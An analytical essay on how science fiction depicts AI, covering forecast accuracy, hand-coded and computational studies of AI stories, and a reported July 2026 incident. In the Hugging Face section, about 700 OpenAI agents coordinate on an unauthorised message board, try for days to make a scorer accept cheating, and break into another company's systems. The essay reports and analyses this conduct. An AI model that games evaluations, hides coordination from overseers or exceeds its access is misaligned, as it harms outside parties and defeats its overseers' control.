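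Kurzweil is the only forecaster whom both Luu and Karnofsky discuss. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had credited him with 86% accuracy, but Luu got 7% from the list that Diamandis cited. Karnofsky relied on volunteers who rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-step scale from true to false. Unfavourable ratings outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one, and about 12% of the ratings were "true". Luu objects that the volunteers skipped predictions as they pleased, so the pooled ratings do not show what share of the predictions came true. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 were closest to "true". He is right about the pooling, but his average is a harsh measure, because a prediction that three volunteers call true and one calls false comes out as only weakly true.

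A hit rate also means little without some idea of how hard the predictions were. Anyone can reach 100% by predicting only what is almost certain. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets when Luu wrote, mostly by betting against people who expected something drastic. Karnofsky admits that he has no clear standard for a good score and relies on his impression of how surprising the correct predictions were. Arb's difficulty ratings help, but its graders already knew what had happened, which makes it hard to judge how surprising something would have seemed in 1964. It would be better to compare each prediction with what well-informed people expected at the time.

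The dispute leaves Karnofsky's conclusion about AI only weakly supported. Luu replies that hours of work and stated probabilities do not help if an important figure is a guess. In one report that Karnofsky used, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing became. That range is a good reason to distrust the report's precision, but it does not make transformative AI unlikely, and neither would a poor score for Heinlein's predictions about space travel. The AI Futures Project's grades for *AI 2027* are more relevant because they concern predictions about AI.

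### The order in which abilities arrived

Plots can be wrong in ways that a list of gadgets would not reveal, such as the order in which inventions appear. In Asimov's "Robbie", as it appears in *I, Robot* (1950), a robot in the late 1990s looks after a little girl. He plays hide-and-seek, carries her on his back and understands what she says, but he cannot speak. The story's talking robot is an immobile mass of wires and coils in a museum, and it breaks down when the girl asks it about other robots.

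Real AI developed in nearly the opposite order, with fluent writing arriving before reliable housework. By the end of 2022, anyone with an internet connection could get fluent essays from a chatbot and pictures from an image generator. When the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid household robot in October 2025, it still planned to have people remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Companies could train language models on an enormous amount of existing text, but there was no comparable record of how hands fold laundry. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noted in 1988 that it was easier to make computers do well on adult reasoning tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. His experience working with robots is a better guide than "Robbie" to what will be difficult.

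Even this miss depends partly on how the prediction is graded. Leech says that while scoring the three authors he often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under another name. A dishwasher does one of the robot butler's jobs, and robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002. The prediction came true decades ago if it meant that machines would take over some housework, but it was wrong if it meant that one machine would do all the chores in an ordinary home before machines could hold a conversation.

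*Her* is more accurate about attachment to software. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after many complained that they missed it. Some said it was like losing a friend. These complaints show that people can become attached to a program with no face or body, as the film's hero does, but they don't show how many users feel that way. The operating system in *Her* chooses to leave, whereas OpenAI withdrew a product. Someone who knew of the risk only from the film might focus on what the program wanted and overlook what the company could change without notice.

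The most capable AI systems in 2026 are programs running in data centres. Science fiction had imagined AI without a human form, as with Colossus and HAL, but Colossus controls nuclear missiles and HAL controls a spaceship. The systems of 2026 mostly act by writing, running code and using other people's computers.

### The Hugging Face attack, point by point

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the usual plot because investigators published so much about it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a large number of agents, each a copy of an AI model working on its own task, whereas earlier coverage often described one rogue system. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and their answers were scored automatically.

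The usual plot in the table is what *R.U.R.*, *2001*, *Colossus*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* mostly have in common.

| | Usual plot | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The machine wants to rule, survive or be free | The agents mainly sought to understand how the scorer worked |
| Number | One mind, or a people united against humanity | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack |
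| Body | Robots, or a ship or weapons under the machine's control | None |
| Visibility | People soon know which machine they are fighting | The victim saw an attack but did not know whose agents were behind it |
| Outcome | Deaths, conquest or a narrow human victory | A break-in and repairs, with no sign of changes to public models or datasets |

The agents' motive took some time to establish. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concluded in August that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, described days of effort to get the scorer to accept cheating. Fortune and METR both describe agents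 trying to do well on a test, and neither mentions hatred of people or a wish for freedom. The boat program that circled for points had a similar fault, but it caused no damage outside its game.

METR's conclusion about motive is the best available, but the evidence has limits. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* adds that OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of access to its models but did not pay the investigators for the report. The investigators relied heavily on what the agents did and wrote, and an agent's written reasons may not be the real cause of its actions. Still, it would be strange to find thousands of messages about a scorer if the agents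 had mainly wanted to escape.

The number of agents is the most striking difference from films about a single AI. METR found that the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Not all of them cooperated, and at least one described what another was doing as malicious and refused to take part.

The machine also never declared itself during the attack. OpenAI's August technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July, before the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but OpenAI did not identify its own models as the source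 until five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. People who expect a rebellious computer to announce its demands, as Colossus does, would have noticed nothing in May.

The outcome was serious for Hugging Face but much less dramatic than a film's. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the attackers gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code, so a worse result was possible even without robots. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered the public models and datasets that other developers download.

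### Choosing the story after the event

A reader can easily find a story that matches the attack on one or two points, but each story fails on others. Asimov's robots go wrong while following instructions, which fits the motive. The Robots of *R.U.R.* organise by sending a manifesto to their fellow Robots, which fits the message board. Colossus has no body and joins forces with another computer, and HAL hides what it is doing. *The Terminator*, which gave Skynet Day its name, matches little beyond the general idea of a computer system doing harm its makers did not intend.

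A match between a film and a later AI incident is weak evidence of foresight if the film was chosen after the incident. Suppose any one film has a 20% chance of resembling a given incident closely enough to impress a journalist, even if its makers had no foresight. If the journalist can choose from 20 well-known films after the incident, the chance that at least one matches is about 99%, treating the films as independent. Now suppose the makers had foresight, and each film had a 40% chance of matching. A match with a film named in advance would be twice as likely with foresight as without it, but a match with at least one of the 20 would be only about 1.01 times as likely. Films copy one another, so the 99% is too high, but a match with a film named in advance would still be stronger evidence.

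The comparison also depends on which incidents are chosen. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described some other incidents as separate from this attack. Those involved the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body that tests AI models, and the security company Irregular. A fair comparison would include them, along with incidents that are too undramatic to remind anyone of a film. It would also have to account for any behaviour that AI systems had learned from stories.

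Anyone who thinks *The Terminator* is a good guide could test that by writing down now what the film leads them to expect from the next serious incident. They might predict a single system that acts to protect itself and tries to hurt people. Someone who prefers "Runaround" might predict a system that gets stuck between badly weighted instructions. After the incident, a third person who favours neither story could mark both predictions on the same five points.

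## Collections of works coded by hand

The claim that science fiction is mostly about robots turning on people covers thousands of works, so a handful of famous ones cannot support it. To check it, researchers assemble a corpus and code it by hand. They choose works by a rule, define a set of categories, and read or watch each work to decide which categories it fits. The definitions have to be narrow enough for different people to apply them in the same way. For example, "the machine kills somebody" is a better category than "the machine is bad", because coders can agree that HAL kills astronauts but may disagree about whether he is bad, since he seems to do it for the sake of the mission.

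### How researchers check the coding

Careful researchers have two people code the same works separately and compare the results. The share of works on which the two agree overstates how reliable the coding is, because people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance.

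Suppose two coders watch 100 films and each decides that 50 of them contain a hostile machine. They give the same answer for 90 films. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would both have said "hostile" for 25% of the films and both "not hostile" for another 25%, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

Now suppose the question is whether the film contains a robot, and each coder says yes to 90 films out of 100. They again agree on 90 films, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement, because both would say yes to 81% of the films and no to 1%. Kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, because the coders were much more likely to agree by chance than before.

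A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means no more agreement than chance would produce. Many researchers treat anything above 0.8 as very good, though this is only a convention. A high kappa shows that the coders applied the categories consistently, not that the categories make sense. Two coders told to count every robot with red eyes as hostile could score close to one and still misjudge dozens of films. Kappa also doesn't measure how well the researchers chose the works, and that choice is the main difficulty with these studies.

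### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019), a paper from the Cambridge programme on stories about AI, surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts its findings into four pairs, each a hope and a matching fear. The stories below illustrate the pairs.

The hope of immortality, or at least of a much longer life, is paired with the fear of inhumanity, the loss of one's identity. In "Be Right Back", a 2013 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, Martha's partner dies in a car crash. She pays for a program that imitates him using his old messages, and later for an artificial body to put it in. The copy looks and sounds like him, but she cannot accept it as the man she knew and eventually keeps it in the attic.

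Ease, the hope for a life without work, is paired with obsolescence, the fear of becoming redundant. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots arrive in a town and sincerely offer to do everything for everybody. Because their purpose is to keep people from harm, they soon forbid any activity that could hurt someone, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy.

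The hope of gratification is that machines will satisfy our desires, and the fear of alienation is that people will then no longer need one another. E. M. Forster imagined this in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops". March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, describes the story's world state, where people live in vast underground cities, connected only by an electronic communications network. The heroine is content with this and finds it a nuisance when her son wants to see her in person.

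The last hope is dominance, or power over others, and the corresponding fear is an uprising in which the machines turn that power on us. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes the bronze giant Talos throwing boulders at invaders of Crete, a story that contains only the hope. *Colossus* contains both the hope and the fear, since the American government builds the computer to make its missiles unbeatable and then has to obey it.

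Cave and Dihal use control to link each hope for AI to a corresponding fear. In a later lecture, Dihal explains that our hopes for AI require machines with humanlike qualities, and that these qualities would also give the machines enough autonomy to refuse us. For example, a robot that can run a household has to decide for itself what needs doing, so it can also decide to do something its owner dislikes.

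This fits "With Folded Hands" and *Colossus* well, but "Be Right Back" less so. Martha's copy of the man she loved never escapes her control. It does almost anything she tells it, which is part of what upsets her, because he would have argued. A machine under its owner's control can also endanger other people. Talos would have endangered anyone invading Crete because he did what his makers wanted. The pairs describe hopes and fears from the point of view of whoever owns the machine, so it is easy to overlook misuse, in which the dominance one person hopes for endangers everyone else.

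The four pairs do not cover every story either. Speedy, the robot in Asimov's "Runaround", gets stuck by accident. He makes nobody redundant and does not rebel, and none of the four fears is really a fear of accidents.

Researchers who start with different categories will find different things in the same kind of film. In *Threat, liberation and relationship*, Kurpicz-Briki summarises a 2024 book by Nadine Hammele on European, North American and Australian films from the 1970s to the 2010s. Hammele left out documentaries, cyborgs and robots from other planets. She found 29 films in which an AI threatens a whole society or particular people, 21 in which an AI needs to be freed from humans who want to imprison, reprogram or destroy it, and 20 about love, family or friendship between a human and an AI. If each film counts once, threat stories make up about 41% of the total. The liberation stories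 have no obvious place among Cave and Dihal's pairs, because the machine is the one in danger.

Hammele also found that the dangerous machines relied mainly on strength and toughness from the 1970s to the 1990s, and on cunning, manipulation and networks in the 2010s.

### 115 fictional AIs on a map

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, coded individual machines instead of whole stories. They held online discussions with 15 members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan and chose seven of them, six critics and one writer, to help select the works. They asked these seven to cover a wide range of periods and media, include works that had made an impact on society, and look for unusual machines. If several machines were alike, the collection included only the original.

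The experts suggested 115 AIs, the oldest from a 1912 story by the Czech writer Jaroslav Hašek and the newest a 2019 creation controlled by slime mould. Two experts scored them on a five-step scale from zero to one for qualities such as friendliness, consciousness, language, learning, connection to a network and human shape. An AI shaped like an animal, for instance, got 0.25 for human shape. Their scores largely agreed (kappa = 0.86).

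A table of 115 machines with a row of scores for each is hard to take in, so the team simplified it with principal component analysis, which looks for scores that rise and fall together. If we measured the height, arm length, leg length and shoe size of a hundred people, the four numbers would mostly go up and down together, and a single number for overall size would preserve most of the differences between people. The method first finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from one machine to the next, then the combination that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

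For the fictional AIs, the leading combination accounted for 24.4% of the variation. Osawa and colleagues called it intelligence because it was higher for machines that could talk, learn, handle many kinds of task and connect to a network. The next combination accounted for 19.0%, and they called it humanity. Both names are their interpretation, since the calculation produces only weights. A map of the machines by intelligence and humanity leaves out about 57% of the variation.

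Osawa and colleagues also sorted the 115 AIs into groups by hierarchical clustering. This method starts with each AI in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members have the most similar scores, until only one group remains. The researchers then choose which stage of the merging to use. They chose the stage with four groups and named each group.

- The 18 machine types have hardly any consciousness or language and do a fixed job, often with damaging inflexibility.
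- The 46 human types look and talk like people. Astro Boy, the robot child of Osamu Tezuka's comics, is one, and the commonest job in the group is housework.
- The 26 buddy types are conscious but shaped like vehicles or equipment, and they work alongside people.
- The 25 infrastructure types are spread through networks and usually manage buildings or other facilities.

HAL is in the buddy group and Skynet is in the infrastructure group. The group names describe what a machine is like and the work it does, not whether it is dangerous, so a machine in the buddy group can still kill crew members, as HAL does.

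The period table below shows how the mix changed. The percentages are calculated from the counts that Osawa and colleagues give.

| Period | Machine | Human | Buddy | Infrastructure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912–1945 | 3 (25%) | 7 (58%) | 2 (17%) | 0 | 12 |
| 1946–1995 | 9 (12%) | 32 (43%) | 19 (26%) | 14 (19%) | 74 |
| 1996–2019 | 6 (21%) | 7 (24%) | 5 (17%) | 11 (38%) | 29 |

The human type falls from more than half of the AIs to less than a quarter, while infrastructure rises from nothing to the largest group. These figures don't establish that writers lost interest in androids once they had the internet to write about, partly because the article appears to contain an error. Its text puts 14 works in the earliest period, 64 in the middle one and 37 in the latest, which does not match the table. If the text is right, eight works move from the middle period to the latest. If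 all eight are human types, that type's share of the latest period would be 15 out of 37, or 41%, about the same as in the middle period. The rise of infrastructure is more certain, because its share still grows from 22% to 30% even if none of the eight belongs to that group.

The more serious problem is the rule that excluded imitations. It would leave out a 2010 novel about a robot housemaid in favor of an older story on the same subject, however many such novels came out that year. Networked AI was still a fairly new idea, so a story about it had a better chance of being included. The rule would therefore produce a similar table even if writers were as interested in androids as ever.

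The machines in the collection are also mostly friendly, with an average friendliness score of about 0.73 out of one, weighted by group size. The human types average 0.84 and the infrastructure types, which include Skynet, average 0.82. This is some evidence against the idea that fictional AIs are nearly all killers, but 107 of the 115 machines come from works first published in Japan or the United States, and almost half come from Japanese works alone. Osawa and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect a Japanese cultural background and that other countries might show different trends.

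Few of the 115 AIs act in large groups. Their average score for "crowd" was only about 0.11, and the human types scored close to zero. Osawa and colleagues remark that people find it hard to imagine an intelligence made up of many simpler ones. Four years later, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together. A reader who grew up reading these stories would have known about disembodied and networked AI but would have been little prepared for AIs that act in large groups.

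### What the films leave out

To find out which risks stories omit, we need to compare the stories with a list of risks from another source. The designer Christopher Noessel tried this in 2018 in *Untold AI*, a series of posts on Sci-fi Interfaces, his blog about technology in films. He started with examples from a workshop he had run and added titles from a Wikipedia list and the film database IMDb, for a total of roughly 120 films, series and single episodes.

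For each title, Noessel asked what it implied people should do about AI now. He ended up with 35 lessons, such as "AI will be useful servants" and "Evil will use AI for Evil", and a title could have several. He then collected manifestos (public statements by groups concerned with the future of AI) and listed what their writers wanted done. He linked each lesson to any related demand. For example, he linked "AI will seek to subjugate us" to the demand that an advanced AI's goals match ours.

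Noessel found 22 concerns with a counterpart on screen. He counts 27 without one, although Sci-fi Interfaces names about 25 of these. The number without a counterpart rose to 29 when he later added Google's AI principles and a manifesto he had helped to write, according to Sci-fi Interfaces' *Sci-fi interface interview with Sebastian Sadowski* (2018). The table lists the named concerns without a counterpart in his five groups.

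| Subject | Concerns that Noessel could not match to a lesson |
|---|---|
| The right kind of AI | Security against intruders; stating how confident the system is; reasons people can understand; a right to object and have a human review the decision; humanlike learning; superintelligent systems that balance one another; reliability |
| Building it well | Research funding; design tools; cooperation between researchers; a sensible level of precision in an AI's model of the world; encouragement of innovation; broad discussion of machine ethics; a wider range of people taking part |
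| Managing the risks | Methods of evaluating risk; upheaval in labour markets; sharing the benefits fairly; liability law; humanitarian law; fair criminal justice |
| Monitoring | Measures of what AI can do and what effects it has |
| Public understanding | Avoiding hype; wider knowledge of AI; better-informed legislators; partnerships between researchers and legislators |

Some of these are requests, such as those for research funding, that no film could be expected to illustrate. But other missing concerns are about harm to ordinary people. For example, a woman whose loan application is rejected by a computer may want to know why, how certain the result was, who can overrule it and whom she can sue. Noessel found no film about any of these questions.

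His explanation is mostly practical. Designing and testing a system is slow and repetitive, and a story about monitoring has to introduce the AI and then the monitor before anything can happen. This fits what we would expect from the needs of a plot.

Misalignment without malice appears on screen, but not often. When Noessel ranked the 35 lessons by how often they occurred, machines that want to subjugate us came third. Machines that pursue their goals by methods most people would find unreasonable came 23rd, those that resist having a harmful goal changed came 25th, and those that interpret instructions in surprising ways came 26th. The last three are close to what many researchers now worry about.

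Noessel did all the coding himself, so agreement between coders can't be measured. He calls the work "much more of a craft than a science" and says the lessons are debatable. A second coder would probably have disagreed with some of his matches. He lists balance between superintelligent systems as missing from science fiction, yet one of his 35 lessons is that multiple AIs balance each other, and he later praised *Colossus* for showing it. He also lists security as missing, but he describes an animated film, *Psycho-Pass*, in which a corrupt government has tampered with a crime-fighting AI so that it ignores officials' crimes.

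The counts also depend on how he weighted the titles. Five *Terminator* films count as five entries, while all 178 episodes of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* count as one. A concern missing from these films may also be easy to find in plays or books. In the play *R.U.R.*, for example, upheaval in the labour market leads unemployed workers to smash Robots.

At the end of the series, Noessel ranked the titles by how well they agreed with the manifestos. *The Terminator*, which people often use as shorthand for a silly fear, came seventh. He gave a point for each lesson that matched a concern and subtracted five for a myth, then multiplied the total by the share of critics who liked the film. The ranking therefore depends partly on reviews. A film with six points and 50% approval scores 3, below the 3.6 of a film with four points and 90% approval.

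### "Pure fiction", eight years later

Some lessons from the films match none of the manifestos' concerns. In Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI*, Noessel calls these lessons "pure fiction" and suggests that writers stop telling such stories or that someone explain them to audiences. He counts 12 but describes only 11. Several of his reasons are less convincing now than when he wrote them.

Noessel set aside the question of whether AIs should have rights or legal status because he thought general AI was a long way off. Legislators and researchers have taken up the question without waiting for general AI. In 2024 Utah passed a law against recognising an AI as a legal person, and in 2025 the AI company Anthropic began a research programme on whether the welfare of its models might matter. Neither development shows that any existing AI deserves rights.

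Another lesson was that AI will be easy to copy, which amplifies any problem it has. Noessel thought this was true but obvious, and secondary because copies of a beneficial AI would do no harm. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of AI models, and a fault that would be a nuisance in one agent can be serious in hundreds that exchange messages.

Noessel also dismissed the quirky computers with human flaws in two comedies. If such personalities became a problem, he wrote, people would probably fix it. The complaints when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o suggest that fixing it may not be so simple. As for *Black Mirror*'s imitation of a dead man, he doubted that copying human minds was a likely route to general AI. He may be right, but companies now sell chatbots that imitate dead relatives from their messages, without copying anyone's brain.

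Most of his other judgements have held up better. Spilling champagne on a computer still does not make it conscious, as it does in the 1984 film *Electric Dreams*. He also rejected the comforting lesson that people will always be able to tell a machine from a human, and predicted convincing fakes.

Noessel's weakest general reason is that AI will mostly be what people program it to be. Programmers write the code that trains a language model, but they do not write its behaviour line by line, and they often discover what it does by testing it. Nobody at OpenAI programmed the agents to spend days investigating how a scorer worked. Noessel's list of pure fiction was partly a forecast about technology, and the people who wrote the manifestos he used as a standard could not predict the next eight years either.

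### Asking experts which stories are missing

In the summer of 2020, researchers interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and the social sciences about the stories people tell about AI. The scholars named *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. Most thought that such stories depict either catastrophe or miracle cures and distract the public from what AI systems really do.

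The scholars wanted stories about ordinary uses of AI. One pointed out that much of AI's use is in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where stories are seldom set. Another cannot drive because of poor eyesight and looks forward to self-driving cars, which their partner would never trust. A story about that couple could raise the question of who benefits from a technology and who has to live with it. Several also asked who was telling the stories, and suspected that technology companies oversell AI because they profit from the excitement.

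The interviewers said they had studied what experts believe about the stories, not the stories themselves. Some of the scholars complained, for example, that science fiction hides the designers and programmers behind the machines. Researchers can check this claim by watching the films, and the Cambridge group's count of AI scientists on screen, discussed below, suggests that it is not true of most influential films.

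The scholars' advice also depended on what AI could do in 2020. One said it was nonsense to think AI could substitute for people, because existing systems were inflexible and handled only narrow tasks. That was a reasonable description of the technology then, but it is a poor guide to which stories are a distraction now that a single model can write software, summarise a contract and hold a conversation. Anyone repeating the interviews today would probably get a different list of missing stories, even if nobody had written a new one since.

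### Who makes AI on screen

Counting characters is easier than judging what a film implies. In *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) counted how often films present women as AI scientists. Of the 142 most influential films featuring AI from 1920 to 2020, 86 (61%) included at least one AI researcher. These films had 116 AI researchers in total, of whom nine (8%) were women. They compare this with 22% among real AI professionals.

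If film-makers had picked the 116 characters at random from a profession that was 22% female, we would expect about 26 women. There were nine, and a number that low would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The comparison is a little unfair, because the films cover a century and the 22% describes the recent workforce. Using only recent films would be better.

The nine female AI scientists include Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in *I, Robot*, Frau Farbissina, a villain's assistant in the *Austin Powers* comedies, and a female emoji. A stricter definition of an AI scientist might have excluded some of them, but it would have excluded some men too. Noessel had left out the robots in *Austin Powers* because he could not tell which parts of a comedy to take seriously. That problem hardly affects a count of women, because an audience sees who is in the laboratory even when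 the scene is a joke.

According to the abstract of *Who makes AI?*, none of the 142 films had a woman as its sole director. This result, too, depends on how the directors' gender is coded. Lana and Lilly Wachowski, who directed four of the films, are transgender women. Both presented as men when they made the three *Matrix* films in the corpus, and Lilly still did when they made *Jupiter Ascending*. A coder who went by the directors' gender today would count four films directed by women.

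The researchers think that these portrayals may discourage women from careers in AI. According to the University of Cambridge, people of all ages tend to associate exceptional intelligence with men, and films often make the AI scientist a visionary genius. The study counted characters and did not follow any viewers, so it does not show whether these films have put anyone off. The image of the lone genius is also misleading about AI risk. Audiences who expect a brilliant man in a private laboratory may not think to ask about a company's managers, its deadlines or the people who decided that a test was safe enough to run.

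### What experts can find and what they cannot count

A panel of experts is a good way to find out what kinds of story exist. Seven Japanese critics and writers knew of works that a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss, including stories older than the term. One example is enough to show that somebody has imagined something, and a panel that knows thousands of books will produce more examples than a researcher with a list of famous films.

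A collection that experts chose for variety cannot show how common each kind of AI is in fiction. If a country's writers had published 1,000 stories about AI, 800 about humanlike robots and 200 about networks, a panel that wanted to represent both fairly might pick 20 of each. The coders could then agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) that half of the AIs in the collection are humanlike, though the share among all the stories is 80%. To estimate that share, the researchers would need a random sample from a full list of the stories, or a computer program that classified them all.

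Expert judgement also doesn't reveal what the public imagines. Osawa and colleagues say that their work shows the range of contemporary popular ideas about AI, but it includes a girl controlled by slime mould, which few people can have had in mind. Films that sold many tickets are a better guide to what people have seen, and only an opinion survey can establish what they believe.

The claim that nobody has told a certain story is the hardest to support. Kurpicz-Briki notes that a search of IMDb for "artificial intelligence" in 2020 returned 735 titles. That is five times as many as the Cambridge group studied and six times as many as Noessel did, without counting novels, plays or comics. Noessel seems to have understood this difficulty, because he put his spreadsheet online and asked readers for titles he had missed. They replied with androids from *The Twilight Zone* and four computers from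 the British series *Blake's 7*.

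## Large text collections analysed by computer

Coding 735 films by hand would take a small team years. A computer can apply the same rule to thousands of texts in an afternoon, so researchers don't have to start from famous titles or a panel's choices. But they lose much of the judgement a human coder would bring. A word-counting program counts "kill" the same way whether the robot kills somebody, is killed or refuses an order to kill.

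### Getting hold of the texts

The full text of a novel is the best source, but most science fiction about AI is still in copyright. *Quantitative thematic diversification and evolution of classical science fiction* (2026) avoids this problem by using only works in the public domain, which leaves out nearly everything recent. The *SF Nexus Corpus* instead publishes books in pieces. It contains 403 mid-twentieth-century books from a collection at Temple University in Philadelphia, divided into chapters and then into chunks of about 1,000 words.

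Libraries also influence what researchers can study. Temple University's *building new wave science fiction corpus* (2017) describes how staff compared donated science fiction with the catalogue and removed exact duplicates. A team chose books for a corpus from these duplicates, which filled about a hundred feet of shelving. This method favours books that sold well, because a novel could be chosen only if somebody had bought it, kept it and given it away, and the library already had a copy.

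For films, researchers can use subtitles, as Gabriel Recchia did in "The Fall and Rise of AI", the last chapter of the Cambridge collection *AI narratives*. Subtitles record what characters say but not what they do, so a program working from them would miss the scene in *2001* where HAL kills three sleeping astronauts, which has no dialogue. A synopsis would include the deaths, but in the words of its writer.

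The Science Fiction Concept Corpus tags more than 2,600 books with concepts from a dictionary, based on whether readers' reviews of each book mention them. The tags show what readers noticed, which may be closer to a public image of AI than the text itself. But a novel with 5,000 reviews will collect more tags than one with five, even if their content is the same.

Some researchers collect only facts about the works. *Time Horizons of Futuristic Fiction* (Wythoff and Leane, 2025) presents such a dataset for about 2,500 English-language works, including novels, films, comics, radio programmes and video games.

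### Stories about AI that never mention AI

The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, so a search for it will miss earlier works such as *R.U.R.* and "Runaround". Researchers usually begin with a longer list, such as "robot", "android", "automaton" and "computer". They can extend the list with word embeddings, which represent each word as a series of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers, so a search for the words closest to "robot" might produce "droid" or "humanoid".

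Every word added to the search list also brings in books that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a library has 1,000 novels, 100 of them about AI, and a search returns 80 novels, of which 60 are about AI. The search has found 60% of the AI novels (its recall), and 75% of the novels it returned are about AI (its precision). Adding "machine" to the list might raise recall to 90%, but if the search now returned 300 novels, many of them mentioning only a sewing machine or coffee machine, precision would fall to 30%.

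Asking a language model for a list requires no search terms but causes other mistakes. The list that Sermanet and colleagues got from Gemini included Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, a story with no robot or AI in it, about a man who becomes more intelligent after surgery.

### Ways to process the words

The simplest method is to count words. A researcher might calculate how often "destroy" appears per thousand words in novels from each decade. Counts are easy to check, but they ignore word order, so "the robot killed the man" and "the man killed the robot" produce the same counts.

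Clustering, which Osawa and colleagues applied to their experts' scores, can also group passages that use similar vocabulary. A related method, the topic model, identifies sets of words that often appear in the same chunks of text, and allows each text to belong to several groups at once. It might group "orbit", "engine" and "crew" into one topic and "mother", "bedroom" and "tears" into another, then estimate that a chapter is 70% the first and 30% the second. The researcher chooses the number of topics and names them, so two people can get different themes from the same books.

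A language model can also classify whole summaries, for example by labelling a fictional AI as a friend or a foe. Because it takes account of word order and context, it can find a hostile machine in a summary that never uses the word "hostile". But researchers can't inspect the rule behind a label the way they could with a list of words, so somebody has to check a sample of the labels by hand.

### Six classes of passage from 113 films

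*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used clustering to study films. The researchers searched IMDb for keywords related to robots and artificial intelligence, chose 113 films and collected 565 pages of synopses. A program called Alceste reduced words to their basic forms, so that "is" and "were" both counted as "be". It then divided the synopses into short passages and sorted these into six classes with distinctive vocabularies. The researchers named the classes themselves.

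| Class | Share of classified passages | Some typical words | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27.07% | grab, fire, door, shoot, gun, truck | The *Terminator* series, *RoboCop*, *9* |
| Support | 22.11% | ship, rebel, imperial, falcon, planet | The *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 16.81% | human, created, artificial, future, scientist | *Blade Runner*, *Morgan*, *Ghost in the Shell* |
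| Production | 13.95% | tell, know, must, enigma, coop | *Interstellar*, *Sunshine*, *The Imitation Game* |
| Rule | 11.78% | says, ask, answer, matrix, phone | The *Matrix* trilogy, *Eagle Eye* |
| Institution | 8.28% | computer, soviet, president, government, military | *Colossus*, *WarGames*, *2001* |

The word lists show how much a few series shaped these classes. "Falcon" is the *Millennium Falcon*, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, and "imperial" refers to the empire its heroes fight. "Coop" is the nickname of the hero of *Interstellar*, and "enigma" is the German cipher that Alan Turing helps break in *The Imitation Game*. That film is in the corpus because it is about a founder of computer science, but it has no AI character.

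The typical words of the two largest classes include none for a thinking machine. The "support" words describe a war in space, and the idea that AI supports humanity comes from knowing that friendly robots accompany the heroes. The "antagonist" words would suit any film with a car chase. In *Terminator 2*, a reprogrammed Terminator rescues a boy from another machine chasing him in a truck. A synopsis of that scene would probably use the "antagonist" words, even though one of the machines is saving the boy's life.

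The 27% in the table is the antagonist class's share of the passages Alceste could classify, not the share of films with a hostile AI. A film with a 20-page synopsis therefore counts ten times as much as one with a two-page synopsis. Alceste classified 73% of the text, so the antagonist class makes up about 20% of the total. *2001* is in the institution class, despite HAL's murders, because its synopsis has more in common with stories about governments and computer systems.

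Peiro and colleagues say that naming the classes depends on the researcher's knowledge of the films. A simple way to test their names would be to remove *Star Wars* and run the program again. If the support class disappeared, it would describe only one series, and we could learn little from it about how film-makers in general imagine AI.

Their claim that the 113 films are all those that deal with AI is also too strong. Another IMDb search in 2020 returned 735 titles. These may include television episodes and irrelevant results, but the difference shows how much the count depends on the search.

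### Half of them villains, for seventy years

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from Stat Significant, a newsletter about statistics and popular culture, provides a much larger count. It used a model trained to classify more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia by whether the film had an AI character and, if so, whether the character was a friend or a foe.

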